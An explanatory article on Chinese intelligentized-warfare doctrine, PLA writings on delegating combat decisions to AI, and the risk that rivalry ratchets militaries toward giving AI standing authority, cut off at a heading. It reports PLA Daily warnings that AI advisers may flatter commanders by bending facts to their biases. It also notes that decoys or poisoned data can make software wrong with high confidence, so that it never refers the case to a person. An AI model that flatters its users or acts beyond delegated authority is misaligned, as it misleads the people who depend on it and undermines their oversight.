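# Chinese intelligentized warfare doctrine and the pressure on rival militaries to give AI command authority

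## What are intelligentized warfare and standing AI authority?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the term China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses for a future form of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) is used throughout sensing, decision-making, strikes and supply. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and its officers have written extensively about the idea since 2017. Official English texts usually translate the term as "intelligent warfare". The broader term "military intelligentization" covers any military use of AI.

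American defence planners cite these writings, along with Russian officials' claims about autonomous forces, when they discuss how fast their own military should adopt AI. A state that thinks its rival is handing decisions to machines may do the same, in steps that are hard to reverse, and those steps could eventually give AI systems lasting authority over military force. Testing this idea requires some Chinese and American terms and a sense of how much weight a given Chinese text deserves as evidence.

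### Three overlapping stages

Chinese military theorists describe modern war as a sequence of three stages, according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a survey of 52 Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA. Mechanization took up much of the twentieth century and replaced human strength with machines. Success depended on how far tanks, ships and aircraft could go and how much they could destroy. Informatization began in the 1990s and linked these machines through networks, and forces won by gathering information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentization adds AI and autonomous systems. AI would take over functions that people used to perform, rather than only assisting people as computers do in informatized forces.

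A mechanized air defence battery has a radar, some launchers and a crew. An informatized battery also receives data from every other radar in the region. In an intelligentized battery, software would work out which launcher should engage which target, and it might also fire.

The PLA has been working on all of the stages at once. The State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, admitted that the PLA had "yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed to improve its informatization, but it also called for faster development of an "intelligent military". In November 2020 the defence ministry announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the five-year plan for 2021–25 then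 directed the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

PLA writers disagree about how sharp a break the third stage would be. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites some who compare AI with gunpowder and the steam engine and expect a military revolution. Two instructors at an infantry college instead call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position in between. He considers AI a branch of information technology, so he sees development as continuous, but he thinks the effect could still be as large as that of nuclear weapons if the technology turns out well enough. Iida thinks Li's position is about as much as all sides of the debate share.

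### How official is it?

Xi (2017) told the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" in *Secure a Decisive Victory in Building a Moderately Prosperous Society*, his report as general secretary to the Party congress of 18 October. Party congresses meet once every five years, and officials study the wording of these reports closely. Pollpeter and Kerrigan start their survey from the day of Xi's report. The 2019 white paper then brought the idea into the government's public account of how war is changing. The 2015 edition had described war as evolving only toward informatization, but the 2019 edition added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", which made the idea official while still placing it in the future.

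The language has grown firmer since. In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the outline of a five-year plan for 2026–30. Nishanth P lists the shift to intelligentized warfare as one of the plan's military priorities in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the outline is the first since Xi came to power to mention an "intelligentized military system". On 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, Xi asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the military's information network, so as to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also insisted on the Party's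 absolute leadership over the armed forces. Xinhua's account does not cover which decisions, if any, the intelligent system should make.

Intelligentization is therefore an official goal, but it is less clear whether it is doctrine in the military sense of approved guidance on how forces fight. CSET found that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps the definitions vague. Most of the 52 articles in the CNA survey contain no explicit definition. The adjective "intelligentized" also appears in weapons advertising, where it proves little. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the weapons Chinese sources described as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles.

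### Algorithmic warfare, in two senses

The related term "algorithmic warfare" has different meanings in the two countries. In the Pentagon, it was the name of a team that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones in the campaign against Islamic State were sending back more video than analysts could watch, so the team's first job was to supply software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. The initial list had 38 classes of object, according to a later Department of Defense account. Work wanted the software integrated in 90-day sprints, citing the need to keep the advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The memo gave the software no authority over what to strike.

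Chinese authors tend to mean something larger. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University describes an "algorithm game" (算法博弈, *suanfa boyi*). As China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?* summarizes it, the side with the better algorithms predicts the battlefield faster and more accurately, finds the best way to fight, and has in effect won before the war starts. Several other authors in the CNA survey also expect war to become a contest between algorithms. Li's version relies on quantum computing and on a "cloud brain" that would link combat units, but China Brief found no concrete steps toward building the cloud brain. Americans will overrate an essay like Li's if they think it describes a programme such as Maven, with a staff and deadlines.

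### How much weight a Chinese text carries

Leaders' speeches, Party congress reports, five-year plans and defence white papers carry the most weight because they commit the institution, but they are also the least specific. White papers are also written for foreign readers. The 2019 edition says in its preface that it aims to help the international community understand China's defence. Another CSET report warns that high-level plans are poor guides to what a military does with AI in practice, and critics can dismiss them as empty rhetoric.

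Textbooks rank next. The best known is *Science of Military Strategy*, which exists in separate versions from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest-level institute for military research, and the National Defense University. A textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers, but it is not an order to any unit. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the university's 2020 edition as the point at which intelligentized warfare became doctrine. A textbook alone cannot establish that, and the PLA has published no guidance to go with it. Reference works rank about the same as textbooks. Tang treats the Academy's dictionary, *PLA Military Terminology*, as authoritative, though the edition Tang cites dates from 2011, six years before Xi's congress report. Regulations that took effect on 1 March 2026 set new procedures and annual plans for work on military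 theory, so later texts may carry more authority than these do.

Essays in *PLA Daily* rank next. It is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. The essays show what the military permits in print, which may not be what it has adopted. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 percent of the articles in the CNA survey, and foreign newspapers often quote it. In 2026, for instance, Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported on a commentary that called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. Articles that individual officers and defence academics publish in youth newspapers, Party weeklies and journals rank lowest. Together with the think-tank reports, they number in the thousands. The two lowest ranks overlap, since many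 *PLA Daily* essays are signed opinion pieces by serving officers. For such an essay, the author's post can be a better guide to its authority than the newspaper's name.

The most authoritative texts have the least detail. Neither Xi's remarks nor the white paper's lines on intelligent warfare name a decision that a machine should make. The writers who do discuss this are mostly essayists. Most of them want people to stay in command, while a minority expect machines to replace them, so foreign analysts can find quotations to support either an alarming or a reassuring reading.

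### Who decides: forty drones

Writers on military automation classify systems by where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. Suppose 40 drones are approaching an air-defence battery. If radar detects them five minutes before they arrive and interceptors take one minute to reach them, the commander has 240 seconds to make 40 decisions, or six seconds for each.

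With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action. Software can still merge the radar tracks, flag probable decoys, rank the rest by danger and suggest an interceptor for each. This is decision support, in which AI sorts information and proposes options, and a person accepts or rejects them. The commander presses a key 40 times, and no missile launches without that approval. The approval may be poorly informed, because six seconds is not long enough to find out whether track 23 is really a light aircraft. If the commander is allowed to approve the whole list with a single key, the term "in the loop" starts to mislead, because the software has picked the targets and the person has only agreed to let it.

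With a human *on* the loop, the battery fires by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. If the commander is distracted, the missile now launches instead of waiting for approval. To save the light aircraft, the commander has to notice it and veto the shot within seconds, with 39 other engagements under way.

When a human is *out of* the loop, no person takes part once the system is running. For example, if jamming cuts the link between the commander and the launchers, the commander learns only afterwards what they hit. People still chose beforehand where to put the battery, what to count as a target and when to turn it on.

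The last two arrangements both involve delegation, which means letting a machine make a class of decisions without a person approving each one. The class can be narrow, such as whether to engage small drones in one sector tonight, or broad enough to cover anything that flies. Delegation meets the least resistance in air defence, even among PLA authors who would keep strategic decisions with people.

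Standing authority is delegation that holds by default, across missions, until someone withdraws it. The loop terms describe a single engagement and leave out how long the permission lasts. If the commander switches the battery to automatic when the drones appear and switches it back after the raid, the machine has had authority for a quarter of an hour, and someone will have to decide again the next night. The authority is standing if automatic is the normal setting, each new crew inherits it, and turning it off takes an order from headquarters. Nobody then has to choose whether to delegate on the night of the raid. A supervisor may still be sitting at the screen with a veto, so standing authority is compatible with a human on the loop. A battery can also run for ten minutes with nobody in the loop and have no standing authority. After a year or two of a standing arrangement, the battery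 may also have no crew left that can do the job by hand.

The same distinction applies further up the chain of command. A regional headquarters could let software decide which cities its batteries cover, or whether to strike the drones' launch sites. Standing authority over such choices would be much closer to command of a force than any authority exercised at a single battery.

### The ratchet claim

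The fear is that rivalry works as a ratchet, in which each side's moves to delegate decisions to AI prompt the other's and are harder to reverse than to make. This requires four steps. First, a rival writes or does something, such as an officer publishing an essay on machine command or an army fielding an automatic battery. Second, the other side sees delegation in it, rightly or wrongly. Third, that side delegates in response, when it would otherwise have kept the decision with people or waited longer. Fourth, it does not go back, even if the rival turns out to have done less than it feared. Any of these steps can fail. A government may correctly read the essay as one officer's opinion, buy more AI without giving up any human approvals, or return its batteries to manual when the crisis is over. An arms race in military AI could still happen in each of those cases, but it would not be a ratchet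 toward machine authority.

A military can buy AI without delegating decisions to it, though the two are easily confused. Work's memo cited capable adversaries, but its first product was to be software for sorting video. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most Chinese authors want people in command. They still advised the US military to increase its own use of AI and autonomy, but they didn't name any decision that a machine should make. Mayer calls the 2020 textbook a "forcing mechanism" for American and allied planning, but the American responses in the article are a command network that links the services and a more dispersed force. A military can build both and still require a person to approve every shot.

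## What do Chinese military writers want AI to decide?

Most Chinese military writers who address this question would let machines make many fast, small decisions in combat and leave people to decide whether to fight, for what purpose and under which rules. They argue that combat is becoming too fast for people to follow, but also that only a human commander can take responsibility for a war. Although these arguments are in tension, PLA authors often make both in the same article, so a foreign analyst who quotes only one can misrepresent their position.

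### Combat too fast for people

Kania (2017) reported in *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" (奇点, *qidian*) on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. They reasoned that as forces compete for the initiative, AI speeds up their decisions and therefore their operations. Eventually, a commander who insisted on approving every action would slow the whole force. So commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in most individual decisions. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command.

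Despite its name, this arrangement still leaves the final decision to a human. Kania also found the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop outside theoretical writing, in a Chinese patent for a system that would let one operator control several drones.

Much of the early enthusiasm came from a 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result. According to Kania, influential strategists took the match as proof that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and strategizing that war requires. One commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. But in Go, unlike in war, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times before the match.

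Kania thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop, but was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, partly because it prefers to centralize control. PLA thinkers probably had no consensus on the matter. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

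Some later authors went further, including the minority in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey who expected machines to replace people in command. Four of the examples appeared in *PLA Daily* in 2019. Li Minghai, who wrote about the "algorithm game", cited AlphaGo and predicted that deep neural networks would take people out of the loop. Li expected people, who now make decisions with support from machines, to end up supporting the machines' decisions. Chai Shan expected AI command systems to replace people because they would run so quickly through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. He Lei thought autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen wrote that weapons with "higher-level AI" would coordinate operations, control the pace of battle and make decisions on their own.

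These are predictions, and an author who predicts something may not want it. PLA writers blur this distinction more than most, because they treat the direction of military change as something an army has to obey. In October 2026, *PLA Daily*'s *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization") opened with a line from Friedrich Engels, who wrote that once armies use a technical advance, it changes the way they fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. An author who accepts this and predicts that machines will make decisions already has most of an argument for letting them do so.

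### The essay of 12 November 2026

Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) have since described in *PLA Daily* how such a force would work. Their article, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of the combat system's intelligentized evolution"), covers the whole "combat system", meaning a force's sensors, command posts, weapons and support.

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng consider the traditional chain of command too slow for intelligentized war, because information climbs level by level to a central node and orders come back down the same way. They would move the main work of command to the stage when people design the rules. People would set common rules of engagement (the orders governing when a force may fire), the limits of each unit's authorization and the logic by which units coordinate. Decision-making power would then pass to a vast number of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) working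 in parallel, each of which would sense, judge, decide and act for itself within those rules. They expect coordinated action to emerge without a centre directing it, and claim two advantages, speed and the ability to keep fighting after losses.

Under this scheme, the commander in the earlier example would no longer have to press a key for each of the 40 drones. Headquarters might write in advance that any launcher may fire at objects below a certain size in its sector, must spare anything sending an airliner's identification signal, and must keep a quarter of its interceptors in reserve. When the drones arrive, the launchers divide the targets among themselves. Jamming the link to headquarters, or destroying headquarters itself, would not stop the launchers.

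Sheng and colleagues describe people moving from in the loop to on the loop, and say they "may" finally move out of it, with the system adapting by itself. Machines would handle sensing, data processing and the most dangerous assaults, while people would concentrate on strategic judgement, risk control and ethical choices. People would become rule designers and "final arbiters" (最终裁决者) rather than operators.

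Sheng and colleagues expect this to happen in three stages, but give no dates. In the first, a military adds AI to its existing structure as an "enhancer" and gets local improvements, while it collects operating data, tests the technology and builds trust between people and machines. The old structure then becomes an obstacle. In the second stage, AI becomes required rather than optional, and the military rebuilds its command structure, decision-making and groupings around it, with flatter organization and partial autonomy. In the third, the system senses, decides, coordinates and develops by itself. They describe this stage as a balance between autonomy and control, and deny that it simply means removing people. As algorithms become more dominant, they write, people have to do more to supervise them and constrain them with rules.

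In the first stage, AI supports decisions and people keep every approval, but their use of it produces the data and trust that the second stage needs. The second stage would be much harder to undo, because a military that has rebuilt its headquarters around AI cannot simply switch back to manual command. Sheng and colleagues present this sequence as progress and do not discuss reversing it.

### Permission written in advance

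Rules of this kind are a form of standing authority, since they carry over from one raid to the next until someone changes them. Sheng and colleagues put no time limit on their rules. A cautious army could make the authority temporary by writing rules that expire daily. But the rules in the essay are meant to spare units the wait for headquarters, and requesting new ones each day would bring back some of that wait.

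Armies have always delegated some decisions through rules set in advance. A sentry has standing orders about when to shoot but does not command the army. Some weapons have long had similar permission, and Kania pointed out that air defence and shipborne missile defence were already highly automated. But a sentry can see when an order makes no sense in the case at hand, and can hesitate, call an officer or refuse. Software applies the rule to whatever fits it, so the people who write the rule have to foresee the unusual cases. The November essay also extends this permission from a few defensive weapons, which engage incoming missiles and aircraft, to every node of a force, including those that attack.

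Sheng and colleagues also want the system to keep learning during the war. They write that fixed advantages no longer last, and that the side whose system develops faster gains more the longer the fighting goes on. They therefore want "offline evolution" in peacetime to continue seamlessly as "online evolution" in battle. By the third week of a war, software that holds a permission may then behave differently than it did in its prewar tests. They recommend verification throughout the system's life and would require stability tests before it enters service, but they do not explain how anyone would retest thousands of learning nodes in the middle of a campaign.

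Their main safeguard within an operation is manual review. They concede that even developers cannot fully see how AI systems reach a result, so an army may not notice a misjudgement in time or know who is responsible for it. They want decisions to be traceable, people to review them at points along the decision chain, and the system to hand a case to a person when its confidence is low.

This could help a great deal. Suppose the software is sure about 34 of the 40 drones and refers the other six. The commander now has 40 seconds for each doubtful track instead of six, which may be long enough to recognize the light aircraft. But if jamming makes all 40 tracks doubtful, the commander must judge them all at six seconds each, with less practice than before. The worst case is an error the software does not recognize. The confidence figure comes from the same system that makes the judgement, so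 a well-made decoy can produce a wrong answer with high confidence, and the software will not refer it to the commander. Sheng and colleagues list poisoned data and deceptive inputs among the dangers. They also warn that autonomous decision-making could spread the failure of one node until the whole system collapses. One of their remedies is a second AI system that would monitor the first and detect and isolate faults.

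### The commander's last word

Meanwhile, *PLA Daily* has increasingly printed the opposite assurance, that human commanders keep final authority over operations using AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the full text of more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number explicitly giving the human commander final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Their reasoning is mostly professional. A 2025 article argues that AI cannot settle who has command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

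The number of articles in the newspaper that mention AI also rose over the same years, from 967 to 2,513. If all the articles with the assurance are among them, their share grew from about 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent, a much smaller increase than the 3.4-fold rise in the raw count. The fairest comparison may be with articles that link AI to command, since an article on drone maintenance has no reason to mention the commander's authority. Lim reports that those articles roughly tripled, so the assurance grew only a little faster than coverage of its own subject. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the assurance, but the figures are weak evidence that the newspaper is insisting on it more strongly than before.

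Lim acknowledges that the search looks for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, and that no one coded each article by hand. The search measures how often the newspaper frames the matter in a certain way, but it cannot show what officers believe. Lim treats the result as evidence of the institution's commitment rather than its sincerity.

More importantly for the question of what machines should decide, Lim's count of phrases cannot separate a writer who wants a person to approve each shot from one who wants a person to write the rules and answer for the results. The phrase "human-in-the-loop", or any explicit statement that a person makes the final decision, counts as affirming the commander's authority. The November essay came out after Lim's period, but it would probably pass because it calls people the final arbiters and demands that they keep ultimate control, even though it also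 lets micro decision centres make decisions.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected Chinese military writers' arguments for keeping people in command. Some writers appealed to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They argued that AI still needs people to invent, build and manage it, and that war remains a conflict between people, whose will an army has to break. Others called war an art as well as a science, and argued that machines calculate better but commanders are better at deceiving an opponent, seizing a chance or acting unpredictably. One writer argued that intelligent machines could not imitate the flexible tactics the PLA had used to beat stronger enemies. Another expected people to be especially good at finding the "Achilles heel" of the enemy's intelligent weapons.

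Several of these arguments are weaker than they look. People can design and build a weapon without controlling what it does in combat. The claim about creativity depends on the state of the technology, and AlphaGo had already surprised professional players with its moves. The argument from responsibility holds up better because it does not depend on how capable the machine is. However well a machine fights, it cannot be court-martialed for its decisions. But a commander can also be held responsible for a rule written in advance, so this argument settles less than its proponents suppose.

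More recent articles raise practical objections to the technology. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026) reported a *PLA Daily* warning that AI models may bend the facts to match their users' biases, which the newspaper called a "severe threat". A commander with such an adviser could keep full formal authority and still decide badly. In November, *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look into the uncertainty of intelligentized command") conceded that AI had made the battlefield more transparent, but argued that uncertainty remained in every link of the chain of command and was now harder to see. *PLA Daily*'s *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules come before algorithms") pointed out that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had not changed war by technology alone. The caution in these articles is easier to believe because it rests on doubts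 about the technology as well as respect for the commander.

### Both arguments on one page

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey cites six articles for the idea of a transition to full autonomy, and its notes also cite five of them as support for the case that people are irreplaceable. Those five include Li Minghai's article, even though it predicts that people will leave the loop, and Chai Shan's, which the survey also lists with the articles that call people the decisive factor. The survey's "minority" thus seems to be largely a minority of passages rather than a separate camp of writers, because the same texts elsewhere reassure readers about the commander's role.

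An August 2026 essay on AI agents also combines machine autonomy with human control. In *把握军事智能体建设规律* ("Grasping the laws of building military agents"), Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) define a military agent partly by its autonomy. A person directly controls a traditional weapon, but an agent can identify targets, assess the situation and plan its actions independently. Agents would take over much of the thinking in combat, so operations would no longer have to wait for people. Yet the three writers want an architecture with "humans in the loop" and want people to keep their leading position.

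Kong and colleagues reconcile human control with autonomous agents by having the PLA settle which steps people lead and which steps agents complete on their own. This is sensible, but it stretches the phrase "humans in the loop", which they apply to a whole system even though some of its steps have no human approval. They don't say whether opening fire is one of those steps, and they ask who would be responsible if an agent decided by itself to kill.

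Kong and colleagues are unusually frank about the dangers of agents. They warn that agents become less predictable as they become more autonomous, and that a misjudgement could set off a catastrophic chain reaction. People who rely on agents may lose their military skills and ability to command, so that the force's fighting power collapses when the system fails. Dependence on one technical path could also "lock in" a military and hold back other ideas. The last two dangers closely resemble the fourth step of the ratchet, in which delegation becomes hard to reverse. Kong and colleagues propose safety valves, ethical rules and better training for people in response, but they still want the PLA to speed up.

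The contrast also appears within a single issue of *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science. Bloomberg reported on two of the issue's articles in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) relayed the report in Ukrainian. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. Scholars from the same university and from the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

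Zhu's rank and post give the article some weight. But "real-time decision-making" may mean choosing an interceptor for an incoming missile or redirecting a division, and the report does not specify which. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), which relays the same Bloomberg story, reports that Zhu also wanted the PLA to work with machines to outpace an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. That sounds more like AI working with people than replacing them. The second article describes decision support, which is the more common proposal.

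### Rivals in the argument

These writers treat rivalry as a reason to move quickly. Sheng and colleagues say that technology, competition and the needs of the battlefield drive intelligentization. They describe major countries competing by publishing strategies, spending more on research and moving AI faster into reconnaissance and command, with each country drawing on the others' efforts. In their account, all of these countries want to move first and avoid falling visibly behind. Sheng and colleagues do not name the United States or cite any decision that a rival has delegated to AI.

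Their passage on battlefield needs comes closer to describing the ratchet. Drone swarms and similar weapons, they argue, are too unpredictable for a force that relies on plans made beforehand, so intelligent technology must be countered with more advanced intelligent technology. They call this using "intelligence to overcome intelligence" (以智克智). If the enemy's swarm reacts in a tenth of a second, a defender who waits for approval may lose. The speed of the enemy's weapons is therefore an argument for delegation, even if the defender doesn't know whether an enemy officer approved the attack.

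The same authors then warn of an arms race. They write that military AI is relatively easy to acquire and spreads in many ways, and that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, cause misjudgements and upset strategic stability. They say international rules are missing or late, and call for ultimate human control and an international framework that sets red lines. The warning may be sincere, but it has no effect on the programme in the rest of the essay. No stage depends on an agreement, and the authors do not propose that China hold back any function while it negotiates.

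Two weeks later, Zhang Xicheng (2026) made the race the main subject of *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"). Zhang compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever hits the buzzer first, and warns that a military that is half a beat slow will rarely get the chance to catch up. Despite this urgency, Zhang does not propose removing any human approval. The proposed remedies concern people and organization: connected data, realistic training, and officers who understand both algorithms and tactics. Zhang also complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old experience and habit.

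### Which decisions, at which level

The two arguments are partly about different decisions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey largely agreed that people should decide when to start and stop fighting and should draw up the plans. They disagreed about who should make decisions during the fighting. One wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally and issue the orders, and called total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Wei Dong and Kai Gao would have people choose targets, assign missions and define success, after which AI weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Three authors in *PLA Daily* put the division more simply in 2020, writing that people set the goals and AI carries out their orders and accomplishes the mission.

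That formula, in which people plan and AI executes, is the closest these writers come to agreement, but it leaves unclear how much AI would decide. "Execute" can mean flying a route that a person has drawn, or finding and killing whatever fits a description. Planning is also less securely a human job now that Zhu wants algorithms to produce the optimal plans. A commander who picks one of three machine-made plans is still in the loop, but the machine has determined the options.

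On the whole, the texts suggest that many PLA authors want machines to make tactical decisions within limits that people set beforehand. The most detailed recent proposal would make this the normal way to run a force. These authors want people to set war aims and rules and to keep responsibility. Hardly anyone asks for a machine to decide whether to go to war or to hold command for its own sake. Only a few authors predict that people will leave the loop altogether, and most of them qualify the prediction. The November essay says only that this "may" happen. The phrase "the commander decides" is compatible with a great deal of delegation, so it does not imply that a person will approve each strike.

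Chinese military writers have not settled how far up the chain of command delegation should reach or how long it should last. *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* ("Getting combat power from 'flexible command'"), published in *PLA Daily* in October 2026, recommends "dynamic authorization" as one way to make command more agile, on the premise that command stays centralized and unified. Letting headquarters widen or narrow a machine's authority as a battle develops would be safer than granting it permanently, provided headquarters can still reach its units. The micro decision centres, however, are meant for when it cannot. An order stating who may withdraw a machine's authority, and what the machine should do when it receives no instructions, would be better evidence of the PLA's intentions than more articles on the commander's final say.

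## What is the Chinese military buying, and does it trust machines more than officers?

The PLA's writings leave open which decisions a machine may make, so foreign analysts have also studied what it buys and tests. Its purchases fit the more cautious writings. The PLA is asking companies for many tools that find targets, combine data and advise commanders, but there is little public evidence that it has given such tools authority over the use of force. China's leaders have reasons to distrust their officers, but so far that distrust seems to have led to tighter control from the top, and there is little evidence that it is leading to command by machines.

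### Nine thousand requests

Much of the evidence comes from requests for proposal, public notices that describe what a buyer wants and invite companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about twelve a day. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, and had the model translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese originals. Their definition of "AI-related" includes data labelling and specialized chips, so the total is a better measure of the range of the PLA's interest than of the number of AI systems it wants.

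Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons system among the requests. Most had small budgets, and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that PLA units were experimenting and did not expect every project to succeed. The PLA probably published the requests to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it, although many excluded companies less than three years old.

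The requests in the study cover decision support, targeting, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and what the PLA calls the "cognitive domain", meaning attempts to shape what people believe. For the last of these, one unit wanted a library of faces and voices for making deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues do not count the requests in each category because many were too vague to classify or covered several tasks, but they noticed a concentration on finding ships and submarines, where the PLA wants to offset American strengths.

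The decision-support requests range from world politics to single targets. For strategic use, the PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wanted tools to help operational commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad. For tactical use, it wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link reconnaissance with supporting fire, and software that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location.

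American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concerned damage assessment. Probasco and colleagues report much less about choosing the weapon and firing it, the steps that matter most for machine authority. This gap may not reflect restraint, because they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies and had no access to classified documents. Software with permission to fire would probably appear in those requests or documents.

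One request that does imply some delegation was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. If each aircraft needed one instruction a minute, a single operator would have three-quarters of a second for each, so software would have to fly the aircraft and probably do much of the work of assigning tasks among them. But the number of aircraft does not determine whether the operator approves strikes. If four of the 80 found a target in an hour, the operator could spend 15 minutes on each before approving a strike.

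### From a request to a machine with authority

When a PLA unit publishes a request for software, that is good evidence that someone in the PLA wanted it, but very weak evidence about what happened afterwards. Suppose the request is for software that assigns interceptors at an air-defence battery. Before that software has standing authority, a company has to win the contract and deliver something that works, the PLA has to buy it for ordinary units, and crews have to use it. A commander then has to set it to fire without approval and leave it on that setting.

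Probasco and colleagues write that the requests do not show whether the proposals led to workable products that the PLA adopted, and that they have no information about how the systems perform. The notices are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

The same three researchers made a bolder claim a month later in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) says that state media might exaggerate what China's uncrewed systems can do, but that the PLA "is delivering". Their example was swarms of aerial drones that the PLA "is developing", which doesn't show that it has delivered them. Their broader point, that the PLA is experimenting quickly and will learn even from systems that fail, has better support.

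A "decision-support" system may also do more than support decisions. Writing in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, proposed an "order-dispatch" model for precision strikes. Commanders would issue a running list of targets instead of assigning each one to a particular aircraft or launcher beforehand. A decision-support system would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and "autonomously" close the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) quote the proposal at length in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND.

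This works much like a ride-hailing app matching cars to passengers. A person may have put each target on the list, but in the passage Wang and colleagues quote, nobody approves the match or the shot. A procurement notice for "decision support" might therefore mean a list of suggestions on a screen or something like Gao and Chen's dispatcher. An analyst would need the technical requirements to tell which, especially any requirement that the software wait for a person's confirmation.

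### What the PLA has shown in use

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA had put its ideas into practice. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, including work from 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most of the research was about using AI in kill chains to recognize targets, predict what an enemy drone will do, plan fire, and coordinate swarms.

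Wang and colleagues found reports of real use mainly in logistics and training. Army, navy and air force units had described using AI to manage warehouses, and many accounts covered its use in education and simulated training. For speeding up combat decisions or getting many machines to fight together, the researchers found "only conceptual discussions" and no concrete applications or published results.

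Secrecy explains some of this difference. A military has much more reason to hide a targeting system than a warehouse, and Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as logistics. Wang and colleagues also had access to only the abstracts or summaries of some articles. Their result gives reason to doubt claims that the PLA has already automated its combat decisions, but it cannot rule out classified systems.

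The public evidence has grown since then, mostly for drones. Beijing's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm control on real aircraft, with one operator in charge of more than 200 drones that could divide reconnaissance tasks among themselves. The parade and the test showed that the PLA has uncrewed vehicles and can coordinate many drones under favourable conditions. Neither involved an enemy jamming the signals or showed who would authorize an attack.

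### The distant "command brain"

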